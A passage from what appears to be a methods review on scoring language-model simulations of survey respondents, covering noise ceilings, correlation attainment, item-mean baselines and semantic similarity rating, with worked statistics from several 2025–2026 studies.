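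| Type of question | Simulator–human correlation | Human retest | Simple ratio | Spearman's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered answers | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Yes or no | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The simple ratio is higher because it divides by the reliability, while Spearman's correction divides by the square root of the reliability, which is larger for any reliability between 0 and 1. A simulator with no noise and perfect knowledge of people's stable opinions would score 1 after Spearman's correction and, on the ordered questions, 1.15 by the simple ratio.

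The correction needs careful interpretation when reliability is low, because it magnifies errors along with the signal. For the economic games, taken one at a time, it raised the interview simulation's correlation from 0.11 to 0.19. A corrected value can exceed 1 if the retest underestimates reliability. The corrected value describes how well the simulator tracks people's stable opinions, not how often it will predict their next answer correctly.

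Noise also weakens the correlations between different questions, so less noisy simulated answers should correlate more strongly with one another. In *From Five Dimensions to Many*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave language models 816 Chinese participants' answers to 20 personality questions and asked them to predict the participants' answers to nine other psychological questionnaires. The correlations between these questionnaires were about 1.4 times as strong in one model's predictions (Gemini 2.5) as in the human answers, which the researchers attribute to the absence of human noise. Answers to questions within each scale also agreed more closely in the simulated data, with an average reliability of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for people.

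Spearman's formula can test their explanation. If two scales each have a reliability of 0.75, noise shrinks their correlation to 75% of its true size, and at 0.87 it shrinks to 87%. The simulated correlations should then be 0.87 ÷ 0.75, or 1.16, times as strong as the human ones, which accounts for less than half of the excess. Noise could explain more than this, because their measure of reliability misses some of it, such as a mood that affects every question on a scale. Liu and colleagues also added random noise to a model's predictions and saw the excess shrink, but added noise would shrink it whatever its cause. When they kept only the 309 participants who answered slowly enough to seem attentive, human correlations rose by just 8%. Models probably leave out noise and also exaggerate how closely traits go together.

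### Correlation attainment

The human figure that Maier and colleagues used for their 57 products is the split-sample correlation, or Rxx. For each random split, they also drew a group of simulated participants as large as each half and correlated its product averages with the first half's, which gives Rxy. They then averaged each correlation over the 2,000 splits and divided:

correlation attainment = E[Rxy] ÷ E[Rxx]

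Their main method reached 90.2% with GPT-4o. They call Rxx the theoretical maximum, but a simulator that knew every product's true average would do better, because only one side of its comparison would be noisy. Its correlation with half the human participants would be √Rxx. The share of that ceiling which a simulator attains is

Rxy ÷ √Rxx = correlation attainment × √Rxx

The paper doesn't report Rxx, but its results imply a value of about 0.80, which is the correlation between simulated and human averages (0.724) divided by the published score (0.902). A perfect simulator would then have scored √0.80 ÷ 0.80, or 112%, and the actual simulator reached 0.90 × √0.80, or roughly 80% of the ceiling. If 0.724 comes from the full samples, which are less noisy than the halves, Rxx is closer to 0.75 and the simulator reached 78% of the ceiling. Either way, it fell about a fifth short of the highest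 possible correlation, while the published score suggests a tenth.

Rxx is still the right standard for a company deciding whether simulated consumers could replace a second human panel, which would also be noisy. But the panel in this comparison is small, with about 82 people, because the surveys averaged 163 participants and each was split in half. By the formula for the reliability of averages, a simulator whose correlation with the true averages is 0.80 is about as informative as a panel of 40 people. That may be good enough for a first screening of ideas, and a panel size is easier to weigh against the price of a survey than a score of 90%.

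The score also depends on how many people each survey happened to include. If V is the variance of the products' true averages, N is the variance of individual ratings, and n is the number of people in each group,

Rxx = V ÷ (V + N ÷ n)

The table keeps the simulator's correlation with the true averages fixed at 0.80 and changes only the number of people in each human group. It does not account for any change in the simulator's own sampling noise.

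| People in each group | Rxx | Rxy | Correlation attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 115% |
| 82 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 90% |
| 163 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 81% |

The same simulator scores higher when tested against a smaller human sample, even though its raw correlation falls. So two published scores are comparable only if the human groups were about equally reliable. The share of the ceiling would be 80% in every row, so it is worth reporting too.

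Correlation attainment also depends on how much the products differ. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 1 point, an Rxx near 0.80 implies that the products' true averages have a standard deviation of about 0.2. Maier and colleagues give both 0.1 and 0.2 for the observed spread, and only 0.2 is consistent with that reliability. Suppose the simulator's averages are typically off by 0.15 points, regardless of the product, and the human groups stay the same size. Its correlation attainment is then 79% if the true averages have a standard deviation of 0.1, 90% if it is 0.2, and 97% if it is 0.4. Spearman's correction doesn't remove this effect, because it adjusts only for human noise. A company that wants to choose among ten similar toothpastes should therefore test the simulator on similar toothpastes. Adding a few obviously bad ideas to the test would raise the score without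 making the simulator any better at telling similar products apart.

### Confidence intervals

Repeating the random split 2,000 times makes the average very stable, but every repeat uses the same 57 products, so the repeats can't show how the score would change with a different set of 57. For a correlation of 0.72 across 57 products, the usual 95% confidence interval is 0.57 to 0.83, which doesn't account for uncertainty in Rxx.

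Maier and colleagues' comparison of their method with a conventional machine-learning model gives some indication of how much the ratio varies. They scored both on 300 random selections of 29 products, and their method averaged 88.3 ± 0.7%. If the 0.7 is a standard error of that average, as its size suggests, scores for single selections had a standard deviation of 0.7 × √300, or about 12 percentage points. Some of that variation comes from splitting the participants only once per selection. Even so, the 95% interval around the 90% result probably extends more than 10 points in each direction, which would include a perfect match with a second human panel.

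A practical way to get an interval for a ratio is the bootstrap, which resamples the data already collected. For correlation attainment, the researcher draws 57 products with replacement from the original 57, recomputes the simulator and human correlations, and divides the first by the second. The middle 95% of the ratios from a few thousand such samples is the interval. Both correlations must be recomputed each time because they vary together, and treating the denominator as fixed would misstate the uncertainty. If the researcher also resamples people, the split into halves should come first. Otherwise, copies of one person can land in both halves and inflate Rxx. When Rxx could plausibly be close to zero, the human data are too noisy to score a simulator, and no method will produce a useful interval.

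For simulations of individuals, the obvious unit to resample is the person. Park and colleagues report that interviews and survey answers together closed 65% of the gap between the demographic simulation's accuracy and people's retest agreement, with an interval of 63% to 66%. The interval is narrow because they had 1,052 participants, but it only accounts for how the result might vary if other people answered the same 150 questions. A claim about survey questions in general would need an interval that resamples the questions too. Park and colleagues resampled both in one test of whether the simulation was closer to the individual than to a demographic stereotype. It was closer to the individual by 3.6 percentage points, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.1.

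Choosing between two simulators doesn't require a ceiling. If a researcher scores both against the same human answers, the denominator is the same, so they can resample the difference between the raw scores directly and detect small differences. Interview simulations scored 0.85 points higher than survey simulations against participants' second-session answers (interval 0.57 to 1.13), but only 0.15 points higher against their first-session answers.

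## Comparing the simulator with a prediction that ignores the person

A simulator can reach a high share of people's retest agreement without knowing anything about them as individuals. In the invented five-point survey used earlier, half the respondents have a stable answer of 2 and half have a stable answer of 4. Under the scoring rule Toubia and colleagues used, which gives partial credit for near misses, people's own earlier answers score 86%. Predicting 3 for everyone scores 75%, which is 87% of the human figure, even though 3 is nobody's stable answer.

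In real data, a prediction that ignores the person can be more accurate than the simulator. Toubia and colleagues compared their digital twins with people's retest and with random guessing, but not with the average answer. Ahn and colleagues added that comparison with an item-mean baseline, which predicts each person's answer to a question using the average answer of other participants. In their reconstruction of the Twin-2K-500 evaluation, people's second answers scored 81.63%, the baseline scored 75.56% and the simulator scored 72.65%. The baseline therefore reached 92.6% of retest accuracy, while the simulator reached 89.0% even though it had hundreds of each person's other answers to work from.

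Correcting for random guessing doesn't change the order. The simulator's chance-corrected score is about 0.60 and the baseline's is about 0.73.

On noisy questions, the item mean can predict a person's answer better than that person's own earlier answer does. The earlier answer and the one being predicted both contain noise, so the average squared error between them is twice the noise variance. The average squared error of the item mean is the noise variance plus the stable variance. The item mean therefore has the smaller error whenever the stable variance is less than the noise variance, which is when reliability is below one half. On the General Social Survey's least reliable questions, a simulator that gave everyone the average answer would have a smaller squared error than a retest in which everyone answered honestly.

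### Removing the average

Ahn and colleagues found the same pattern in four datasets, using simulators that other researchers had built. The first is Twin-2K-500. The second, usually called the mega-study, comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, in which Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to 19 new studies and put the same questions to their digital twins. The third is ANES, a US election survey from 2016, with the GPT-3 predictions from Argyle and colleagues' work on "silicon samples". The fourth, SocSci210, collects 210 social science experiments. Its simulator was trained on human answers from 170 of them and tested on the other 40.

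To measure knowledge of individuals, Ahn and colleagues subtract each question's average human answer from both the real answers and the predictions. They then correlate the two sets of deviations across all people and questions, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = [correlation of (answer − item mean) with (prediction − item mean)]²

This is the share of the variation between people that the predictions could explain after the best linear adjustment. The item-mean baseline explains none of it.

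| Dataset | Model | Simulator accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-study | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| ANES | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The definition of accuracy varies by dataset, so scores are comparable only within a row. In every row, the baseline beats the simulator, and the simulator explains little of the variation between people's answers.

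Subtracting the human average from the simulator's predictions leaves behind any error in the simulator's own average, and this accounts for a small part of the low R². When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the simulator's own averages instead, the mega-study figure rose only from 4.4% to 5.7%.

The simulators' predictions captured some differences between individuals. De-meaned R² was 4.44% when each mega-study prediction was matched to the right person. Ahn and colleagues also shuffled the predictions 10,000 times among participants in the same study, and de-meaned R² never exceeded 0.036%.

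It may seem odd that a simulator with some knowledge of individuals does worse than a prediction with none. The reason is that its predictions vary too much for how little they explain. Suppose a simulator gets every average right, its predictions have k times the standard deviation of the real answers, and they correlate with those answers at r. Its average squared error, as a multiple of the baseline's, is

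1 + k² − 2rk

The simulator's squared error is smaller than the baseline's only if k is less than 2r. In the mega-study, k was typically 0.63 and r was about 0.24 (the square root of 5.7%), so the simulator's squared error would be about 10% larger than the baseline's. Shrinking the predictions toward the average until k equals r would make it about 6% smaller than the baseline's.

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, and they count this as a distortion. It is one if the goal is a realistic-looking sample, but the same answers varied too much for predicting individuals. *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports an extreme case of unjustified variation in simulations built from demographic facts. Politics explained only about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

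### How much of the difference between people is predictable

A low de-meaned R² could mean that people's answers are too noisy to predict. Ahn and colleagues tested this with the repeated questions in Twin-2K-500, splitting each answer in three steps.

Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a 100-point scale and one respondent answers 80. The first step separates the item mean, 60, from her deviation, +20. If her answers would average 74 if she were asked many times, the second step divides the deviation into a stable signal of +14 and noise of +6. If she tends to answer 4 points above average on every question, the third step divides the stable signal into a person signal of +4 and a person-by-item signal of +10, which reflects her view of this particular question.

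The retest showed that noise made up 38.8% of the variance in people's deviations. A predictor could therefore explain at most 61.2% of the variance, and the simulator explained 5.3%. Most of the stable variance was specific to particular questions.

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
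| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |

For a simulator, learning that someone gives high ratings in general is less important than learning how that person responds to particular items. The person's earlier answer recovers only 58% of this person-by-item signal because it contains noise, but that is nearly six times as much as the simulator recovered.

How good this simulator looks depends heavily on which score is used. Its de-meaned R² of 5.28% corresponds to a correlation of 0.23 with people's deviations from the mean. People's retest correlation was 0.61, so the noise ceiling is the square root of that, 0.78.

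| Score | Calculation | Simulator | Item-mean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of retest accuracy | 72.65 ÷ 81.63 | 89% | 93% |
| Share of the retest correlation | 0.23 ÷ 0.61 | 38% | None |
| Share of the noise-free correlation | 0.23 ÷ 0.78 | 29% | None |
| Share of the stable variance | 5.28 ÷ 61.2 | 9% | None |

The accuracy figure covers all 17 repeated tasks, including 40 yes-or-no purchase decisions, while the other three figures cover only the 49 questions with ordered answer scales. The drop from 89% to 38% therefore reflects different questions as well as a different score. But the baseline's lead over the simulator comes from the same 17 tasks as the 89%, so the choice of questions can't explain that lead.

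The 29% and the 9% describe the same result, since 0.29 squared is about 0.09. The 29% is better for judging how well the twins tell people apart, because it is on the familiar scale of correlations and allows for human noise. The 9% is more useful for estimating how much a simulator could reduce prediction error.

### The mega-study

Peng and colleagues' 19 studies are a harder test than Twin-2K-500's own repeated tasks, many of which are famous experiments that may appear in models' training data. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and the news. Peng and colleagues preregistered the outcomes and main performance measures. They gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to over 500 questions and compared the results with those for smaller personas.

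| Information in the persona | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of answers about personality, intelligence and economic preferences improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographic facts alone, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They did improve the correlation. (It is above zero even without a persona because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

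Accuracy and correlation can diverge because shifting every prediction by the same amount can change accuracy but not correlation. In the invented survey, a simulator that predicted each person's stable answer plus 1 would have a correlation of 0.87 with the real answers, the highest any predictor could achieve. Its accuracy would be 75%, the same as for predicting 3 for everyone. Accuracy can therefore understate or overstate how much a simulator captures about individuals, so a study should report both measures.

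The mega-study participants answered only once, so their noise ceiling is unknown. If 61% of the variation between them was stable, as in Twin-2K-500, the ceiling would be 0.78 and the twins would have reached about a quarter of it. If only 30% was stable, they would have reached 36% of the ceiling. Noise alone could explain the result only if the answers were far noisier than in either case.

A correlation calculated across questions for each person is much higher, but, as in the economic games, a simulator can score well on it by knowing the typical answers. Ahn and colleagues correlated each mega-study participant's answers with the twin's predictions and got an average of 0.35. Using the average of the other participants' answers as the prediction gave 0.42. Zhang and Ma tested several other models on the Twin-2K-500 tasks and found medium to large correlations across questions. Most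 of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than chance.

### Richer personas, newer models and fine-tuning

Richer personas improved predictions in the mega-study when GPT-4.1 was set to give its most likely answer each time (a temperature of zero). De-meaned R² rose from 0.10% without a persona to 2.19% with 14 demographic facts, and the full survey record only doubled that, to 4.44%. At the default temperature, which makes answers more random, a short summary of the survey record did better than the full record, by 3.69% to 3.05%.

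How the record is organized also affects accuracy. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, rearranged each person's Twin-2K-500 answers into three parts: background, how the person makes decisions, and how they evaluate things. In a test with 100 respondents, this raised accuracy by 1.27 percentage points with one small model and 1.19 with another. For comparison, the simulator in Ahn and colleagues' reconstruction was 2.9 points behind the item mean. The gains could come from the model learning more about individuals or just getting closer to the average.

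Newer models did not clearly help either. With the full record, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro scored between 2.19% and 3.44%. All of them ran at their default temperature, so the fair comparison is with GPT-4.1's 3.05%. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, and Park and colleagues' scores rose with a newer model, so the result doesn't establish how well current models would do.

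Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers, brought the spread of simulated answers closer to the human spread but made the answers worse at predicting individuals. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 answers raised the spread of its mega-study answers from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but reduced the person-by-item signal it recovered from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points of the variance between people. In Twin-2K-500 itself, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced this signal from 5.67 to 0.52 points. The correlation between simulated and human item means also fell, from 0.77 to 0.59 in the mega-study and from 0.70 to 0.29 in Twin-2K-500.

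SocSci210 shows that testing on new participants in familiar studies can also make fine-tuning look much more successful than it is on new studies. After ordinary fine-tuning, the simulator's de-meaned R² was 7.57% on the studies used in training and 0.73% on the 40 new ones. A variant trained on pairs of better and worse answers scored 3.65% and 1.83%. GPT-4o-mini, without fine-tuning, scored 1.50% and 1.77%.

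Missing information doesn't fully explain the low scores, because the survey records in the personas contain more about individuals than the language models used. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard linear method for data with many variables, to the same records. It reached a de-meaned R² of 9.00% in the mega-study and 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times the language models' scores. The regression had an important advantage, because it learned from other participants' answers to the question it was predicting. Even so, it explained only a quarter of the stable variance in Twin-2K-500.

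### Other simple predictors

Demographic facts alone make a useful baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* tested four language models, given only demographic descriptions, on 10 questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. One baseline was a lookup table that gave the most common answer among real people with the same demographics, and the others were conventional statistical models trained on the same facts. On the US questions, the best language models only tied with the lookup table and were less accurate than the trained statistical models. On the World Values Survey, every language model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The gap remained after the researchers gave partial credit for near misses.

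*LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) uses a baseline that draws on the person's other answers without reasoning about them. Survey questions with similar wording tend to get similar answers, so a model might do well by finding the known answer that best matches the new question. To predict an answer this way, the baseline turns each possible response into a sentence, converts the sentence to an embedding (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and picks the response closest to one the person has already given.

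The researchers compared simple text matching with three language models on two surveys, hiding some of each respondent's answers. In a survey about automated cars, the language models always did better. In a survey about light electric vehicles, none of them was clearly better when only 20% of the answers were known, but two were when 50% were known. The researchers suggest that the models may have seen the automated-car data during training, since those data are public and the other survey's are not. These are only two surveys, but they show that a language model's advantage over simple text matching depends on the survey and on how many of the respondent's answers the model is given.

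Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The best average correlation across people was 0.59, three times the mega-study figure. This is probably partly because the persona and the test questions came from the same survey, whose questions about work, family and household equipment are closely related. Knowing someone's job can help a lot in predicting their working hours, but it helps little in predicting their view of online advertising. The 0.59 is also the best result from 60 combinations of model and method.

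Park and colleagues' simulations fit this explanation. Even on scores that give no credit for typical answers, the simulations came much closer to the human retest on political questions than in the economic games, where the personas were less relevant. Ahn and colleagues also found much better recovery on questions about people's own policy views than on most others. They call the pattern of good averages and little individual knowledge "item-mean surrogacy". It is thus a common result that researchers should test for, not a fixed property of language models.

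### When individual accuracy doesn't matter

Ahn and colleagues accept the objection that many studies need only accurate averages. In Maier and colleagues' product test, for example, the simulator has to predict the item means themselves, so the item-mean baseline isn't a competing prediction.

A simulator can also reproduce an experiment's average effect without predicting how individuals differ. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 comparisons between two experimental conditions in Twin-2K-500 and measured how well the twins predicted who would answer higher or lower than others in the same condition. The median correlation was 0.028. In an experiment on framing, which describes the same outcomes as gains or as losses, the effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among the twins, but the correlation was 0.003.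 The highest correlation, 0.26, was in an experiment where the twins' average effect was in the opposite direction from people's.

This defense works only if the averages are good. Across 133 mega-study questions, simulated and human item means correlated at 0.77, so the twins predicted fairly well which questions would get high answers. Their levels were less reliable: the twins' mean answer was on average 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues equate this with the error from asking about 10 people, but their calculation squares the average distance, which overstates the number of people. The average of n people's answers typically differs from the human mean by 0.8 ÷ √n standard deviations, which equals 0.35 when n is about 5.

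A second objection is that the item-mean baseline has an unfair advantage because it uses human answers to the question being predicted, which a researcher with a new question doesn't have. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) left out majority-answer baselines for this reason. It compared prompts containing personas built from a Dutch household panel with similar prompts containing no information about the person. GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of people's answers on the panel's core questions without a persona, 50.7% with demographic and other background facts, and 53.1% with relevant earlier answers added.

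Across five studies of privacy decisions, *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that predicting the most common answer to each question was 48.8% accurate, while the best language model was 40.4% accurate. The paper notes that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the model had not seen anyone's privacy decisions, but includes the comparison to show how much general norms can predict.

The objection is right that the baseline's higher score doesn't mean a company should use item means for a question nobody has answered. But it isn't a good reason to leave the baseline out, because without it a reader can't tell whether 89% of retest accuracy is impressive. A researcher who reports a share of retest accuracy already has human answers to every test question and can compute the baseline from them. The baseline also needs few answers in practice. In the mega-study, averaging five real answers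 to a question would typically have worked about as well as averaging the twins' answers.

For some uses, the comparison is entirely fair. If a simulator fills in answers for people who skipped a question, the other respondents' answers are available, and the simulator is worth using only if it predicts the missing answers better than a prediction based on those answers.

### Baselines to report

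A test of individual predictions should report the human retest along with several simpler predictions, all scored on the same people and questions.

| Baseline | Human answers it needs | What a better score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | The simulator does better than chance |
| The same model without a persona | None | The persona helps |
| The simulator's own average for each question, given to everyone | None | The differences between simulated people are accurate enough to use |
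| The average or commonest human answer | Other people's answers to the question | The simulator predicts more than the typical answer |
| A regression on the persona's facts | Other people's answers to the question | The model uses the persona better than a standard method |
| The known answer with the closest wording | The person's other answers | The model does more than match similar questions |

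The simulator's own average deserves more use as a baseline. It needs no human data, and it would probably have had a smaller squared error than the individual twins in the mega-study, by the calculation earlier in this section. Shuffled predictions also belong in the report, as a check that any remaining signal comes from the right persona. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with personas predicted best on questions where people's answers varied widely, while models without personas predicted best where people mostly agreed. An overall average could hide both patterns, so it is better to make these comparisons question by question.

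The best single prediction to make for everyone depends on the score. It is the most common answer for exact matches, the median for average distance, and the mean for squared error. Ahn and colleagues used the mean with scores based mainly on distance, so a baseline that used the median would probably have beaten the simulators by slightly more.

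## Asking for free text or for a number

Language models asked to choose a number on a five-point scale tend to pick one near the middle, so their answers vary much less than people's. Maier and colleagues argued that the format causes this, and that the same models give realistic answers when they reply in words. Their results support the claim that free text makes the spread of answers more realistic, but the evidence that it also improves the ranking of products is weaker.

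The team, from the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, had 57 surveys covering 9,300 Americans in all. Each survey tested one idea for a personal-care product on a separate group. The team used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to simulate each participant with a demographic persona, sampling two replies to the purchase question each time. They had also tried other models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5, but kept GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash because those two gave the most consistent responses across formats.

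### From a written reply to a rating

The researchers compared three formats. In direct rating, the model replies with a number from 1 to 5. In follow-up rating, the model first writes a brief reply. A fresh copy of the same model then converts the reply to a number, using a prompt that tells it to act as an expert on Likert ratings and gives examples of which statements deserve which rating.

The third format, semantic similarity rating (SSR), starts from the same written replies but converts each one to a set of probabilities. The researchers' reason is that a reply such as "I'd probably buy it. I like that it's easy to use" could reasonably count as a 4 or a 5, and a single number hides that ambiguity. The conversion has six steps:

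1. Write five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from something like "It's very unlikely that I'd buy it" to "It's very likely that I'd buy it".
2. Use an embedding model to convert the reply and each statement to embeddings.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the reply and each statement. This is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
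4. Subtract the smallest of the five similarities from all of them.
5. Divide each result by their total, so that the five numbers add up to 1.
6. Repeat with five more sets of reference statements and average the six distributions.

If v and w are two embeddings, v · w is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |v| is the length of v, then

cosine similarity = (v · w) ÷ (|v| × |w|)

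Steps 4 and 5 give the probability of rating r, where sᵣ is the similarity to statement r and s_min is the smallest of the five:

p(r) = (sᵣ − s_min) ÷ [(s₁ − s_min) + (s₂ − s_min) + … + (s₅ − s_min)]

Here is the calculation for the reply above and one set of statements, with invented similarities.

| Rating | Similarity | After subtracting 0.52 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |
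| 2 | 0.57 | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.325 |

The average rating is 3.9. Without the subtraction, all five probabilities would lie between 0.17 and 0.22 and the average would be 3.1, because sentences about buying something have similar embeddings even when they mean opposite things. The subtraction always gives the least similar statement in a set a probability of zero, but a rating that gets zero in one set can still have a probability above zero after averaging over all six, if a different rating's statement is the least similar in another set.

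The method also has two settings. One adds a small amount back to the rating whose statement was least similar to the reply. The other, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T before rescaling. Setting T to 0.5 in the example would increase the average from 3.9 to 4.1. For their main results, Maier and colleagues left both at neutral values, 0 for the first and 1 for T.

### The spread of the answers and the ranking of the products

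The researchers compared distributions using KS similarity, named after the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two distributions. Suppose 5%, 5%, 15%, 35% and 40% of people choose ratings 1 to 5, so that 25% choose 3 or lower. If every simulated consumer answers 3, then 100% choose 3 or lower. The largest gap is 75 percentage points, so KS similarity is 0.25.

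When GPT-4o rated product slides directly, it usually answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. Its average KS similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.72 for follow-up rating and 0.88 for SSR.

Correlation attainment, which measures how well the simulation orders the products, improved much less, from 82% to 85% and 90%. Direct rating did well on this measure because correlation doesn't depend on the level or spread of the ratings. GPT-4o's product averages were all close to 3, but it gave its occasional 2s and 4s mostly to the right products. When the researchers prompted the models to use the top of the scale more, the distributions improved slightly but the ranking got worse.

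Those figures are for GPT-4o given images of the slides. The researchers also ran Gemini, and repeated the tests with only the text of each slide.

| Model and material | Attainment: direct | Follow-up | SSR | KS similarity: direct | Follow-up | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 81.7% | 84.7% | 90.2% | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, text | 89.6% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
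| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 80.2% | 92.1% | 90.6% | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text | 67.5% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

SSR has the most realistic distribution in every row, usually by a wide margin. It leads much less consistently in ranking. With text, GPT-4o ranked the products better when it gave a number directly, and with Gemini the follow-up ratings were as good as SSR. Averaged over the four rows, attainment is 80% for direct rating, 80% for follow-up rating and 84% for SSR. With only 57 products, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

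How the researchers presented the product affected the ranking more than the rating format did. When they switched to presenting it in text, SSR's attainment fell by 8 points with GPT-4o and 18 with Gemini, though they describe the loss as mild. A company with a fixed budget for improving its simulation might do better to work on the product material first.

### Spread within replies and between people

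SSR can produce a realistic distribution even if the simulated consumers don't differ from one another as real ones do. Each reply alone produces a spread of ratings, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points in the worked example. If every simulated consumer wrote the reply in that example, the panel's ratings would still be spread over four of the five options. Compared with the human distribution used above to explain KS similarity, this panel would score 0.93, better than GPT-4o's 0.88.

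A simple check is to split the variance of the simulated ratings in two:

total variance = variance of the replies' average ratings + average variance within a reply

Only the first part reflects differences between simulated consumers. If nearly all of the variance is in the second part, the realistic spread comes from the conversion, and the simulation can't show which kinds of people like the product.

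A high KS similarity is also easy to get when the products have similar ratings. The average human ratings in these surveys were so close that predicting the same pooled human distribution for every product would probably score about 0.9, despite giving no information about which product people prefer. This baseline is worth reporting beside the simulator's score, as is the item-mean baseline for individuals.

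### Removing the persona

Maier and colleagues came close to running that baseline when they removed the demographic facts from the prompt. The distributions became more realistic, but the ranking became much worse.

| Model and material | SSR similarity with and without persona | SSR attainment | Follow-up attainment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 0.84 → 0.91 | 82.5% → 47.4% | 69.2% → 41.2% |
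| Gemini, text | 0.80 → 0.91 | 73.0% → 57.4% | 73.5% → 58.0% |
| Gemini, image | 0.80 → 0.91 | 90.6% → 15.5% | 92.1% → 64.3% |

Without a persona, the models responded positively to nearly everything. The SSR averages for Gemini with images were almost all close to 3.9, near the human average of 4.0, and varied between products by only 0.08 points. A researcher who looked only at the distributions would have chosen the prompt without a persona, even though the resulting simulation could barely rank the products.

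The paper's main text reports 50% for Gemini with images, using only the best of the six sets of reference statements. Averaging over all six, as in the main results, gives 15.5%. The researchers conclude that a model without a detailed persona makes too little use of the product description. The follow-up ratings point to another cause in this case. They came from the same written replies and reached 64%, so the replies did differ between products, and SSR lost most of that information.

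Demographics might also improve the ranking because each product had its own participants. Both people and models gave lower ratings when the person had money problems, so if some products happened to get poorer participants, a model could reproduce part of the ranking from the personas alone. Showing every product to the same set of personas would test this.

### Reference statements tuned on the test surveys

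The researchers adjusted the SSR reference statements by hand for the same 57 surveys on which they report results, and they acknowledge that the statements might work less well elsewhere. They describe SSR as needing no training data, and it doesn't train a model on human answers. But if they used the survey results to choose the wording of the statements, those results influenced the simulator.

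One experiment gives some idea of how much the tuning helped. The researchers asked Gemini a second question from the same surveys, about how relevant the product was, and wrote three new sets of statements for it. SSR's attainment was 82%, compared with 91% for purchase intent, while follow-up rating stayed at about 91%. SSR still matched the distribution of human answers more closely, at 0.81 against 0.62. SSR's lower attainment would be expected if tuning had improved its ranking on the first question, but relevance may just be harder to express in reference statements.

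Tuning probably matters less for the comparison with LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning model. After training on the human answers to 28 surveys, LightGBM reached 65% attainment on the other 29, compared with 88% for SSR with GPT-4o. Follow-up rating, which doesn't use the reference statements, also scored higher, at 83%. LightGBM's inputs were only each product's category, price tier and source, and the participants' demographics. The language models were given the whole slide, so their lead is good evidence that they used details of the product and not just its general type.

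To avoid the problem, researchers can write and adjust the statements using some of the surveys and report results only for the others. They can also keep the statements and change the product. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (Pandey and Jajoo, 2026) has since used SSR in a test of sunscreen concepts.

### How accurately each method reads a reply

A bad simulated rating can come from an unrealistic reply or from a poor conversion of a realistic reply into a number. Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested the conversion separately. He collected 69 human-written replies on eight subjects, such as satisfaction, trust and purchase intent, and assigned each one the rating he thought it expressed. He then checked how often each method matched his rating. His version of SSR uses a different formula from the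 original to turn similarities into probabilities, and rounds the average to a whole number.

| Method | Exact matches | Within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the reply | 87% | 100% |
| GPT-4o reads the reply | 83% | 100% |
| SSR with OpenAI embeddings | 77% | 100% |
| SSR with Voyage embeddings | 67% | 91% |

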